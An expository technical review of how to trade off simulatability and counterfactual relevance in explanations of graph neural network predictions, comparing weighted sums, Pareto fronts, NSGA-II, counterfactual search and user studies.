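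No weight can return B because subgraphs cannot be blended. A paper is either in an explanation or not, so no subgraph can be 79 per cent A and 21 per cent C. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a finite set of subgraphs. Williams and Cai warn that the weighted sum may work poorly on non-convex problems such as set covering, where one chooses whole sets from a list. Choosing whole nodes for an explanation is a similar task.

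GNNExplainer and CF² let edges count fractionally during the search, so explanations can be blended. But the theorem also requires a blend to score at least as well as the average of the explanations it combines, and this generally isn't guaranteed when scores depend on the output of a GNN with several layers.

Where the theorem does not apply, the front may or may not have dents. In the toy model with nine identical neighbours, the explanations with one, two and three neighbours are each optimal for some range of λ, so all three are supported. The front has no dent in this model, even though the two objectives conflict.

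### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced points

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2020) cites a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis on points that no weight can reach. The 1997 paper is also well known for pointing out that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced points, even when the front is convex.

The reason is that λ corresponds to a slope. On a smooth front, the weighted sum selects the point where ν falls at a rate of λ units per unit of |μ|. Equal steps in λ therefore change the steepness at the selected point by equal amounts, but the distances it moves along the front can be very unequal. Suppose the front is ν = −|μ|³, with |μ| between 0 and 1. The selected point is where λ = 3|μ|². Raising λ from 0 to 3 in four equal steps gives |μ| values of 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.00, so the first step crosses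 half the range.

The effect can be stronger with few candidates. In the toy model, eight of the ten weights from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 select the explanation with one neighbour, one selects the explanation with two, and one selects the explanation with three.

### Trying many weights

A weight sweep addresses both faults by trying many values of λ and collecting the winners. It removes the need to commit to one λ in advance, and a fine enough grid also deals with the uneven spacing, though it returns many repeated answers. But no grid can find B, because every λ selects A or C. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) states that weighted sums generally recover only supported points.

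*Non-inferior set estimation* is a more efficient sweep, which Cohon and colleagues published in 1979 ("non-inferior" is another term for Pareto-optimal). It calculates each new weight from the points it has already found. Raimundo and colleagues describe the steps for two objectives:

1. Optimize each objective on its own. This gives the two ends of the front.
2. Take two neighbouring points and calculate the weight at which they tie.
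3. Find the best solution at that weight. If it beats the tied pair, it lies between them on the front, and the pair becomes two new pairs.
4. Continue with the pair that leaves the most room for undiscovered points. Stop when the room is small enough for every pair, or after a set number of points.

In the running example, the first step returns A and C, which both score 0.06 at λ = 0.4. This shows only that no candidate has a ν above −0.02 or a |μ| above 0.90. A candidate with both values would score −0.02 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.34, so a better one could still exist. The third run finds nothing above 0.06, so the search ends. This proves that no supported candidate lies beyond the line from A to C, but the search has not found B. If B had a |μ| of 0.45, it would score 0.08 and the third run would find it.

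The method addresses the spacing problem by directing each new run to a gap in the front, but it cannot find points in the dents. How much this matters depends on the front. Raimundo and colleagues tested their extension of the method, which handles three or more objectives, on knapsack problems. These involve choosing whole items to pack, so the fronts consist of separate points and may have dents. They report that the extension was still competitive with other methods.

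One of their two measures was hypervolume, the size of the region dominated by the points a search finds. It changes little when a search misses a candidate like B. Measured from a corner at ν = −1 and |μ| = 0, A and C together dominate an area of 0.686, and B would add only 0.030. A search that misses B, the only compromise available, still gets about 96 per cent of the possible hypervolume.

### A sweep over text classifiers

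Resck and colleagues applied non-inferior set estimation to a problem that suits it. They wanted text classifiers whose explanations agree better with human judgement, and they had texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label. They trained each classifier on a weighted sum of two losses. One penalizes wrong predictions, and the other penalizes the classifier when it does not respond more strongly to the marked words than to random words from the same text.

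The main experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech, and the method produced 30 classifiers along the front. A classifier trained on the first loss alone was 84.8 per cent accurate. The one whose explanations best matched the marked words was 0.8 percentage points less accurate but scored 1.1 points higher on that match.

The convexity theorem applies to this sweep because Resck and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the final classification layer, which makes both losses convex. They note that complex neural networks without this property need a different algorithm. The theorem covers only the losses on the training data. On new data, the two goals did not always conflict. For a simple tweet classifier based on word frequencies, the weights they chose improved accuracy by 0.24 points and the match by 0.40.

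The spacing of the weights also matters. Resck and colleagues chose one classifier for each of nine combinations of dataset and model. The weight on the first loss ranged from 0.64 down to 0.002, with the rest on the second loss. An even grid of 30 weights from 0 to 1 would have had no weight between 0 and about 0.034. At a weight of exactly 0, the classifier no longer learns from its wrong predictions, and its performance collapses.

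This is good evidence that a sweep can work when the problem is convex, but weak evidence about GNN explanations. Resck and colleagues adjusted continuous parameters rather than choosing whole nodes, and they traded a model's accuracy against how convincing its explanations look, rather than ν against |μ|.

### Do the fronts of GNN explanations have dents?

Liu and colleagues write that their front is non-convex and contains dents, to explain why the balanced variant of their method may not work well. They don't use this as an argument against the weighted sum, although it is arguably the clearest one.

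Liu and colleagues' description of the dents also limits the argument, because they say that the candidates there are well balanced but have low values on the objectives. If so, they would not want many of the candidates that a weighted sum skips. But B lies in a shallow dent, only 0.02 below the line from A to C, and a user could reasonably prefer it to both A and C.

The paper gives neither the number of unsupported candidates nor the depth of the dents. Both would be easy to obtain, because the search already computes ν and |μ| for every candidate. For each target node, one could count the Pareto-optimal candidates that lie below a line joining two others. If there were few, or if they lay very close to the line, a sweep would lose little.

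### Does it matter if B is missing?

Someone who shows many explanations can do better than always showing B by mixing A and C. Suppose there are 1,000 predictions, each with the same three candidates. Showing B every time gives an average ν of −0.10 and an average |μ| of 0.35. Showing A for 785 predictions and C for the other 215 also gives an average |μ| of 0.35, but raises the average ν to −0.08. Choosing between A and C at random for each prediction, with a 79 per cent chance of A, has the same effect in the long run.

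For every unsupported candidate, some mixture of two other candidates does better on average. The points on a straight line between two candidates are exactly the averages that mixtures of the two can achieve, and an unsupported candidate lies below such a line. If only averages over many explanations matter, the weighted sum misses nothing of value. Published comparisons of methods often report such averages, as Liu and colleagues do, so they could not show that candidates like B are missing.

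But a reader who asks about one prediction sees one explanation, not the average of the mixture. Under the mixture, about one reader in five gets C, whose ν is three times as far from zero as B's. The others get A, whose |μ| is little more than half of B's. If the choice is random, a reader who asks the same question again may get a different explanation.

Whatever the value of λ, either A or C scores higher than B, so a reader who trades the two qualities at a fixed rate will always prefer one of them to B. B is useful to readers who do not trade at a fixed rate, such as someone who would reject A because its counterfactual relevance is too low and C because its simulatability is too low.

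## Should a gain on one objective make up for a loss on the other?

A reader who would reject both A and C does not trade simulatability against counterfactual relevance at a fixed rate. Liu and colleagues argue that the same is true of people in general, and would object to ν + λ|μ| even with a well-chosen λ, because it lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on the other.

### How far can compensation go?

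In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on the other. Suppose the GNN gives databases a probability of 0.90 on the full graph but only 0.10 on a fourth candidate, D. D points to the wrong field, and its ν is −3.52. Removing one node from D lowers the probability further, to 0.001, which makes the match so much worse that |μ| is 4.67. At λ = 1, D scores 1.15 and beats C, which scores 0.60.

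A low weight makes this unlikely. At λ = 0.2, D scores −2.58 and A has the highest score, 0.02. D would need a |μ| of about 17.7 to beat A, so the removal would have to push the probability of databases below one in a billion. The objection to compensation therefore matters most when λ is large.

### The two-stage hypothesis

Liu and colleagues borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking, and System 2, which is slow, effortful thinking. They conjecture that a reader first uses System 1 to check whether an explanation reproduces the prediction. If it does, the reader uses System 2 to work out from the counterfactual which part caused the prediction. A reader who noticed that D points to the wrong field would dismiss it at once, and its high counterfactual relevance would not help.

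If the hypothesis is right, counterfactual relevance should affect acceptance strongly when simulatability is high and only weakly when it is low. A study can test this.

### The 2021 user study

Liu and colleagues chose five target papers from Cora. For each paper, they generated one explanation subgraph with high simulatability and one with low simulatability. They paired each explanation with two counterfactual subgraphs that differed in counterfactual relevance.

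In each of the ten cases, subjects saw the original graph, the explanation and, in random order, the two counterfactual subgraphs. Histograms showed the GNN's probabilities for the seven classes on each graph, and colours showed the predicted class of every node. The researchers recruited people who had used Google Scholar and presented the survey as an evaluation of a search engine. They trained the subjects on two sample cases but did not tell them about the two measures.

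After each case, subjects answered four questions on a scale from 1 (very little) to 5 (very well). In shortened form, the questions were:

1. How well does the explanation reproduce the prediction on the full graph?
2. How important is the part missing from the first counterfactual subgraph for the prediction on the explanation?
3. How important is the part missing from the second one?
4. How far would you accept the probabilities if the model had computed them on the explanation instead of the full graph?

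The researchers dropped one subject who gave the same answer to every question. The other ten each rated ten cases, for a total of 100 scores per question.

Acceptance, the answer to the fourth question, was clearly lower for explanations with low simulatability (t = −6.4). A two-way analysis of variance found a strong interaction between the two measures (p < 0.00001), meaning that the effect of one on acceptance depended on the level of the other. Acceptance was highest when both were high.

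Subjects also found a removed part more convincing as a cause when its counterfactual relevance was higher (p < 0.01), regardless of simulatability. This suggests that |μ| measures something people recognize. But Liu and colleagues warn that a convincing part may not be the true cause, because the target paper's own text affects the prediction both directly and through the messages its neighbours send back.

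One result fits the hypothesis badly. Acceptance of explanations with low simulatability was mixed, and some subjects rated them 4 or 5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to subjects analysing the explanations in depth, but their hypothesis says readers seldom do that once an explanation has failed the quick check. The study reports no reading times or other evidence of the order in which subjects reasoned. The questionnaire asked about simulatability first, then the counterfactuals, then acceptance.

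### How reliable are the results?

The t-test compares 50 ratings with 50 others and apparently treats all of them as independent, although they all came from ten people rating ten subgraphs. Differences between generous and strict raters largely cancel out because everyone rated both kinds of subgraph, but differences between subgraphs do not. If one of the five subgraphs with low simulatability looked odd, for example, all ten people might rate it lower.

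If 30 per cent of the variation within each group came from differences between the subgraphs people rated, the variance of each group's average would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the value used in the test, and t would shrink from −6.4 to about −3.3. A better analysis would probably still find an effect of simulatability, but the evidence would come from ten people and five papers from one dataset.

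The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Subjects judge how well the explanation reproduces the prediction by comparing the explanation's histogram with the one for the full graph. They can compare the same two histograms to decide whether they would accept the explanation's probabilities in place of the original ones. Part of the link between simulatability and acceptance is therefore built into the questionnaire. The acceptance question doesn't mention the counterfactuals.

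It is also unclear how the study measured the interaction, because Liu and colleagues do not explain how they assigned acceptance ratings to high or low counterfactual relevance. Each case showed a more relevant and a less relevant counterfactual together, but subjects gave only one rating per case. Counting that rating under both would have made the interaction exactly zero, so they must have grouped the ratings in some other way. If they divided the ten cases into four groups, each group held an average of 2.5 cases, and differences between the groups could reflect the particular papers in them.

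### Does an interaction rule out compensation?

Even a well-measured interaction would not show that people refuse to trade one quality for the other. The table gives invented average ratings for three ways readers might combine the two. The last column is the effect of counterfactual relevance at high simulatability minus its effect at low simulatability.

| How the qualities combine | Both low | Only relevance high | Only simulatability high | Both high | Interaction |
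|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| They multiply | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Relevance counts only if simulatability is high | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When the two qualities multiply, they interact, yet readers accept an explanation that is high only on relevance exactly as much as one that is high only on simulatability, so a gain on one fully makes up for a loss on the other. An interaction is evidence against simple addition, and so against this particular weighted sum, but it does not rule out other kinds of trade-off.

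Liu and colleagues describe acceptance as mixed when simulatability is low, regardless of counterfactual relevance. This pattern is closest to the last row. They show the ratings for the four conditions as histograms and do not report the averages, so readers cannot check how closely the ratings match that row.

They reject the weighted sum because a low value on either measure suppresses acceptance. But this also happens in the first row, where the qualities simply add. They need evidence that no realistic gain on one measure restores the acceptance lost on the other.

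A study with two levels of each measure also can't show how people respond to small losses. Readers may reject an explanation that points to the wrong field but accept a slightly worse match in return for a clearer cause. For instance, moving from A to B lowers the probability of databases given the explanation from about 0.85 to 0.79. Both explanations still point clearly to databases, and nothing in the study suggests that readers would refuse this trade.

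### A minimum requirement fits the hypothesis at least as well

If readers check simulatability first, the natural rule is to set a minimum for ν and compare only the candidates that meet it on counterfactual relevance. With a minimum of −0.15, C and D fail, and B beats A. This rule treats the two objectives differently, as the hypothesis does.

D has the highest |μ| of the four candidates, so no other candidate dominates it, and it is on the Pareto front. Replacing the weighted sum with a front therefore does not remove D, the explanation that readers would dismiss first. Liu and colleagues write that explanations on the front can be high on one objective and low on the other, and that such explanations are not useful.

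Their discussion of the experiments also relies on an unstated minimum requirement. They call a gradient-based method and the balanced variant of their own method "not feasible" because of low simulatability. Yet the gradient-based method has a higher average |μ| than their main method on five of the nine datasets, and the balanced variant on six. The main method does not dominate them on those datasets, so the objection must rest on a minimum for ν.

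No single minimum would justify these exclusions on every dataset. The gradient-based method has an average ν of −0.066 on Citeseer, and the main method has an average of −0.199 on Musae-Facebook, a network of Facebook pages. Any minimum high enough to exclude the gradient-based method on Citeseer would also exclude the main method on Musae-Facebook. The minimum would have to vary between datasets, and Liu and colleagues raise the same difficulty about λ.

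### Does a weighted sum predict satisfaction?

To look for compensation, researchers can ask people to rate several qualities of an explanation and check whether a weighted sum of those ratings predicts their overall satisfaction. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 counterfactual explanations in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. In one explanation, a woman with a high-school education and below-average pay must get a bachelor's degree to earn above average. The analysis included 196 of the 206 participants.

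Participants rated their satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility (whether the suggested change is realistic), trust (whether it would bring about the promised outcome) and completeness. A linear regression, a weighted sum of the seven ratings plus a constant, accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. On the six-point scale, an extra point for feasibility or trust raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36.

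This regression predicts almost exactly the same satisfaction for an explanation rated 6 for feasibility and 1 for trust as for one rated 3.5 for both, if the other ratings are equal. If people required both qualities, they would be much less satisfied with the first explanation, and a random forest, which can learn such requirements from data, should predict satisfaction better than the regression. But on explanations not used to train either model, both accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

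These results favour compensation, but the test is weak. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, and Domnich and colleagues conclude that people form one integrated impression of quality. Explanations that were strong on one quality and weak on the other were therefore probably rare, and only such explanations can show whether people require both.

The regression gave fairness almost no weight (0.017), yet every explanation with low fairness also had low satisfaction. People may require a minimum of fairness and care little about it beyond that, or the low-fairness explanations may have been poor in other respects.

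None of the seven qualities corresponds to ν or |μ|, so the study cannot refute the two-stage hypothesis. But it shows that people's judgements of explanations can follow a weighted sum closely, and Liu and colleagues would need to explain this to extend their claim beyond GNNs.

### Acceptance is not understanding

Acceptance and satisfaction are opinions about an explanation, and a person can like an explanation that has taught them nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) demonstrated this with 189 people, who were asked to decide at what age fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money.

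During ten practice scenarios, one group received no explanations. A second received empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. A third received useful explanations that gave the reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. In a test without help, the average error was 2.5 years for the group given useful explanations, 3.1 years for the group given empty ones and 2.9 years for the group given none. The difference between the useful and empty groups was statistically significant, but both were equally satisfied with the computer agent that had explained the answers.

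People who felt that the explanations had helped them made smaller errors on average (a correlation of −0.32). But people did not rate the useful explanations as significantly more helpful than the empty ones.

Chen and colleagues found an even weaker connection for explanations that language models write about their own answers. They asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were and measured precision, which is how often the answers readers infer from an explanation match the model's actual answers to related questions. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02. Noisy ratings cannot account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.39.

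A larger and better version of the 2021 user study could therefore settle how simulatability and counterfactual relevance combine to produce acceptance, but not how they combine to produce understanding, which may require a different balance.

### Can readers predict the model's answers?

Recent studies measure understanding by showing someone a model's answer to one question and asking them to predict its answer to an altered question. The studies compare the accuracy of predictions made with and without the model's explanation, and the gain shows how much the explanation helped.

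In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave this test to 28 people. The researchers took 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered and altered each in seven ways. With explanations, participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer.

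Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models, whose accuracy rose by 15 to 32 percentage points on average. On the items that people had judged, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, although there were two possible answers. Simulated readers can be useful for comparing explanations, but they are a poor way to measure how much people understand.

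A larger study with simulated readers found more consistent benefits. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer 7,000 altered inputs. Most of the inputs described people, such as heart patients, and the alterations changed only one or two details. To compare results fairly, the researchers divided each gain in accuracy from the explanations by the largest gain possible. For example, a rise from 70 to 76 per cent is 6/30, or 20 per cent, of the possible gain. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

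About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. In one case, a model had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model swerved. The stated principle fits the original answer but gives the wrong prediction for the altered case. This is a good reason to judge explanations by more than how well they reproduce one prediction, but it doesn't show that readers need a minimum of each quality.

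*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is the study that comes closest to separating the two qualities. It used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with three language models giving explanations and another language model reading them. For some of the explanations, a separate method altered parts of the passage to find which parts most affected the answer. This resembles a search for high counterfactual relevance. The table shows the range of gains across the three models.

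| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Influential part, rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The most influential word was useless on its own, while the most influential sentence helped considerably. Influence on the answer was evidently not enough without some context, as one would expect if readers needed both qualities. But needing both qualities does not explain why adding the word to the sentence made the explanation less helpful.

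The large gain from step-by-step reasoning also overstates how much the reader learned about the model that wrote the explanation, because much of the gain came from information about the question. Reasoning from one model, Llama, raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when the reader predicted the other two models' answers.

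None of these prediction studies varied simulatability and counterfactual relevance independently, so they neither support nor refute a joint requirement. Their method could still provide the outside standard that λ lacks. Researchers could show A, B and C to different groups of readers and ask each group to predict the GNN's output after small changes to the citation network. If the readers of B made the most correct predictions, no weighted sum of ν and |μ| would return the most useful explanation. If the readers of A or C made the most correct predictions, a weighted sum with a suitable λ would return it.

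## What does a Pareto front show, and how is it computed?

Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say which of A, B and C would teach readers the most about the GNN. A weighted sum still returns just one of them, while a Pareto front keeps all three and gives their values on both objectives, so the user can compare them before choosing.

### Options and prices

At λ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.08 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.15 for C, so the user receives C. From that score, the user cannot tell that A matches the full-graph prediction almost perfectly, or that a compromise exists between A and C. The front shows both facts. It also shows the price of each move, meaning the simulatability that the user gives up for each unit of counterfactual relevance gained:

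| Move | Loss in ν | Gain in absolute μ | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| B to C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| A to C | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Each exchange rate is also the λ at which the two candidates tie. A weighted sum requires the user to choose a rate before seeing the candidates, while a front shows the available rates first. The user can then judge a concrete exchange, such as whether to let the probability of databases fall from about 0.85 to 0.79 in order to raise |μ| from 0.20 to 0.35. The rates also reveal the dent at B, because the first step away from A gives up more per unit gained than the second.

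Dandl and colleagues similarly argue that a good counterfactual explanation is hard to define in one formula, and that a weighted sum risks arbitrarily reducing the options to a single candidate, leaving no room to discuss the trade-offs. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024), which deals with predictions about business processes, notes that users can see the trade-offs directly in the Pareto set.

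The options on a front can differ in content as well as in scores. Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, give the example of a GNN that labels a Bitcoin address as illicit. One Pareto-optimal subgraph shows a launderer moving a large sum through a series of transactions and splitting off a small amount at each step. Another shows many shadow addresses passing small amounts along long paths to one destination, and a third combines the two patterns. An investigator who received only one of the first two would miss the other pattern. But dominance does not guarantee this variety, because two Pareto-optimal subgraphs may differ by a single node.

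### Which candidates can everyone discard?

A search also produces many candidates that nobody needs to consider. Suppose it has found three explanations besides A, B and C, with (ν, |μ|) of (−0.05, 0.10) for D, (−0.40, 0.60) for E and (−0.15, 0.30) for F. (This D is not the earlier candidate that pointed to the wrong field.) A dominates D, C dominates E, and B dominates F.

A user can discard D, E and F without choosing an exchange rate, or even having one. This assumes only that the user never thinks less of an explanation for being better on one objective. The assumption holds even for people who set minimum requirements instead of trading one objective for the other. For instance, someone might require a ν of at least −0.15 and a |μ| of at least 0.30, and consider every explanation that passes equally good. F would pass, but so would B, so this user loses nothing by discarding F.

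The assumption does not cover qualities that neither objective measures. If F contains papers that the reader knows well and B contains obscure ones, the reader may sensibly prefer F. Dandl and colleagues call such wishes hidden preferences. They designed their method to return varied explanations, which makes it more likely that one suits the user.

### Finding the front by sorting

With two objectives, one pass through a sorted list finds the front. The list orders candidates by ν from best to worst, and those with the same ν by |μ| from highest to lowest. The pass keeps each candidate whose |μ| is higher than that of every candidate before it.

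| Candidate | ν | Absolute μ | Best absolute μ so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.20 | none | keep |
| D | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | discard |
| B | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | keep |
| F | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | discard |
| C | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.35 | keep |
| E | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | discard |

The procedure works because every candidate higher up the list has a ν at least as good. If one of them also has a |μ| at least as high, it dominates the current candidate or equals it on both objectives. Candidates further down cannot dominate the current one because they have a worse ν, or the same ν and no higher |μ|. When Pareto-optimal candidates are equal on both objectives, the procedure keeps only the first. That is enough to draw the front, but a user who wants every Pareto-optimal explanation needs to keep the others too.

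Liu and colleagues write that eliminating all dominated candidates takes time quadratic in their number, as comparing every pair does. For 10,000 candidates, comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons, while sorting takes roughly 130,000. With three or more objectives, the single pass no longer works, because one number is not enough to track the best values so far. Liu and colleagues skip the elimination because they choose one explanation by its rank sum, and this choice always lies on the front.

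### How GNN-MOExp lists the candidates

Before anyone can sort the candidates, a search has to produce them. Liu and colleagues call their method GNN-MOExp, short for Graph Neural Network Multi-Objective Explanations. For each target node, it works as follows:

1. **Restrict the search.** The search covers only nodes within two links of the target, because the GNN has two layers.
2. **Number the nodes and edges.** A breadth-first search visits the target's neighbours first and then their neighbours, and this fixes an order. Every subgraph then has exactly one description, a list of edges in that order, so the program can recognize a subgraph it has already seen without comparing shapes.
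3. **Grow subgraphs.** A depth-first search starts with the target alone. It adds one adjacent edge at a time and follows each branch as far as possible before backing up. It skips any edge that would close a cycle or exceed the limit of C nodes. After exploring every valid subgraph that contains a given edge, it sets that edge aside, so it never lists a subgraph twice.
4. **Run the GNN.** The method runs the model once on each subgraph, calculates ν and stores the value in a table.
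5. **Score the pairs.** For each explanation subgraph G and each smaller subgraph G̃ inside it, the method looks up the two stored values and calculates |μ|.

In this example, a target paper has links to papers P and Q, and Q also has a link to a fourth paper, R. With C = 4, the search lists six subgraphs. The last column gives every smaller connected subgraph that still contains the target.

| Number | Papers besides the target | Possible counterfactual subgraphs |
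|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | P | 1 |
| 3 | P, Q | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | P, Q, R | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | Q | 1 |
| 6 | Q, R | 1, 5 |

There are 12 pairs to score, but the GNN needs to run only six times, because each stored ν serves several pairs.

The search could miss some pairs. Liu and colleagues write that a subgraph becomes a counterfactual of its descendants in the search tree, meaning the subgraphs that the search reaches by adding edges to it. The search reaches subgraph 3 through subgraphs 1 and 2, but not through subgraph 5. If the method scores only ancestor-descendant pairs, it would find 9 of the 12 pairs. It would test the effect of removing Q from subgraph 3, but never the effect of removing P while keeping Q. If P is the stronger evidence, the method would then understate the |μ| of subgraph 3 and might leave it off the front.

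The definition of the problem allows all 12 pairs, and the code may well include them. If it doesn't, a simple fix is to complete the table first and then look up every smaller subgraph.

GNN-MOExp needs only the model's outputs, not its parameters or gradients, so it works for any type of GNN and for models whose owners keep the parameters private. But it has to run the model on subgraphs it chooses, and it needs the probabilities of all classes to calculate ν, so a service that returned only the predicted class would not be enough.

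### How long does a full list take?

Liu and colleagues set C to 4 and the maximum distance from the target to 2. They report that listing and evaluating all valid subgraphs of a node takes at most 3 seconds on average on Cora and Citeseer, using an ordinary computer. They tested their explanations on 30 per cent of the nodes. In Cora, that is about 810 papers, which would take about 40 minutes at 3 seconds each.

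They give the worst case as exponential in the number of nodes, which is correct if the subgraphs can be of any size. A target with 100 neighbours that have no other links has 2¹⁰⁰ connected subgraphs, or about 10³⁰. With a limit of four nodes, it has 166,751. For the nine neighbours of the toy model, the same limit reduces the number from 512 to 130. Even a graph of 100 nodes that are all linked to one another has only about 2.5 million acyclic subgraphs with up to four nodes that contain a given target. The number of subgraphs therefore grows polynomially with the size of the neighbourhood when C is fixed, but rises steeply as C increases.

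Polynomial growth can still be steep. With C = 4, ten times as many neighbours means roughly a thousand times as many subgraphs. In Liu and colleagues' list of datasets, Cora has 3.9 edges per node, and Amazon-Computer, another network of products that customers buy together, has 41.8. The search is feasible on Amazon-Computer, since they obtained results for it, but they report running times only for Cora and Citeseer, which are among the sparsest of the nine datasets. An average also doesn't show the nodes with the most neighbours, which take the longest.

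### When nobody can list every candidate

The search space is much larger for counterfactual explanations of tabular data than for four-node subgraphs. A loan application may have nine features, some of which can take any value in a range. Even a search that tried only ten values for each feature would have to test a billion combinations.

Evolutionary algorithms examine a small part of such a space and use good candidates to guide the search for better ones. They approximate the Pareto front without needing derivatives (*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, 2022). Dandl and colleagues adapt a well-known one, NSGA-II (the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm), as does *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*.

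A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates. In each round, it creates new ones by mixing the feature values of existing candidates and changing some values at random, then selects which candidates survive. With a single objective, the candidates with the highest scores survive, but NSGA-II selects survivors using two other rules.

The first rule, non-dominated sorting, divides the population into layers. The first layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, forms the next layer in the same way from those that remain, and repeats this until every candidate is in a layer. In the example, A, B and C form the first layer. D, E and F form the second, because none of them dominates another. The algorithm then fills the next population with whole layers, in order, until one no longer fits.

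The second rule, crowding distance, decides which members of that last layer survive. For each objective, the algorithm measures the gap between a candidate's two neighbours in the layer and divides it by that objective's range. It adds up the results and prefers candidates with high totals, because they have few others near them. The candidates at the two ends of a layer always come first. If the next population had room for five, D and E would join A, B and C, and F would drop out.

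Neither rule involves a slope, so candidates in a dent, such as B, can survive.

### Dandl and colleagues' search for counterfactuals

Dandl and colleagues call their method MOC, for Multi-Objective Counterfactuals. It minimizes four quantities:

- **Distance from the desired prediction.** This is zero if the model's output falls in the range the user wants.
- **Distance from the original applicant.** It is the average change across all features. A numerical change counts as a fraction of the feature's range, and any change of category counts as 1.
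- **Number of changed features.**
- **Distance from the nearest real applicant in the data.** This discourages suggestions that describe nobody who is likely to exist.

Dandl and colleagues adapted NSGA-II to this task in several ways. Random changes tend to alter more and more features over time, so MOC occasionally resets some features to the applicant's original values. In the first population, features with a large influence on the prediction are the most likely to differ from the original. MOC also calculates crowding distance in both the features and the objectives and adds the two with equal weight, so two explanations with similar scores can both survive if they recommend different changes.

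The demonstration of MOC used the German credit dataset, with 522 complete records and nine features. The applicant was a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months for a radio or television. The model predicted a 0.41 probability that she was a good risk, and MOC searched for changes that would raise it to at least 0.5.

MOC found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86 per cent also reduced the amount. From the full set, the applicant could learn that shortening the loan was the most important change and that borrowing less would often be part of the solution. A single counterfactual could not have shown that the duration mattered in every case.

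The other 54 left her with a probability below 0.5. MOC treats the distance from the desired prediction as one of four objectives, so a suggestion that changes very little can be Pareto-optimal even though the bank would still refuse the loan. Dandl and colleagues used MOC's optional penalty, which moves such candidates to the last layers, but they still had to filter the results afterwards.

MOC has its own settings, such as the population size and the probability of changing a feature. Dandl and colleagues chose them by testing the method on six other datasets and comparing the hypervolume of the fronts it found. These settings are easier to justify than λ because they affect how well the search works rather than which trade-off counts as good, and they can be judged by a separate score, hypervolume.

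### What an incomplete search gets wrong

NSGA-II is not guaranteed to find the true front. MOC stops after a set number of rounds or, if the user prefers, after several rounds in a row without improvement. It may miss good candidates, and nobody can tell how many without knowing the true front.

Suppose a search finds every candidate in the example except B. Only B dominates F, so F now appears to be Pareto-optimal, and the search returns A, F and C. Moving from A to F worsens ν by 0.13 and improves |μ| by 0.10, a loss of 1.30 in ν per unit gained in |μ|. Moving from A to B, the best compromise, would lose only 0.53 per unit. A user who would have accepted B might decide that F loses too much and stay with A.

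Discarding D and E is still correct, because A and C dominate them whatever other candidates exist. An incomplete search can therefore keep a candidate that an unexamined one dominates, but it never wrongly discards a candidate as dominated. The options and trade-offs it reports are provisional until someone has examined every candidate or proved that the rest cannot change them.

### Skyline explanations

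A complete front can be too long to be useful. Qiu and colleagues report that, in their tests, Liu and colleagues' method may return around 200 subgraphs. This count evidently includes more than the single explanation the method selects, but a user who wanted to see all the options would have to read them all. Qiu and colleagues' method returns at most k subgraphs, where the user sets k.

They call the result a skyline explanation, after the database term for a Pareto set. The user chooses the measures. The experiments use two fidelity measures, which are close to sufficiency and necessity, and conciseness, which favours small subgraphs. Size is an objective here, whereas Liu and colleagues impose a fixed limit on it. For a subgraph to qualify as an explanation, the GNN must either predict the same class from the subgraph alone or predict a different class when the subgraph is removed from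 the graph.

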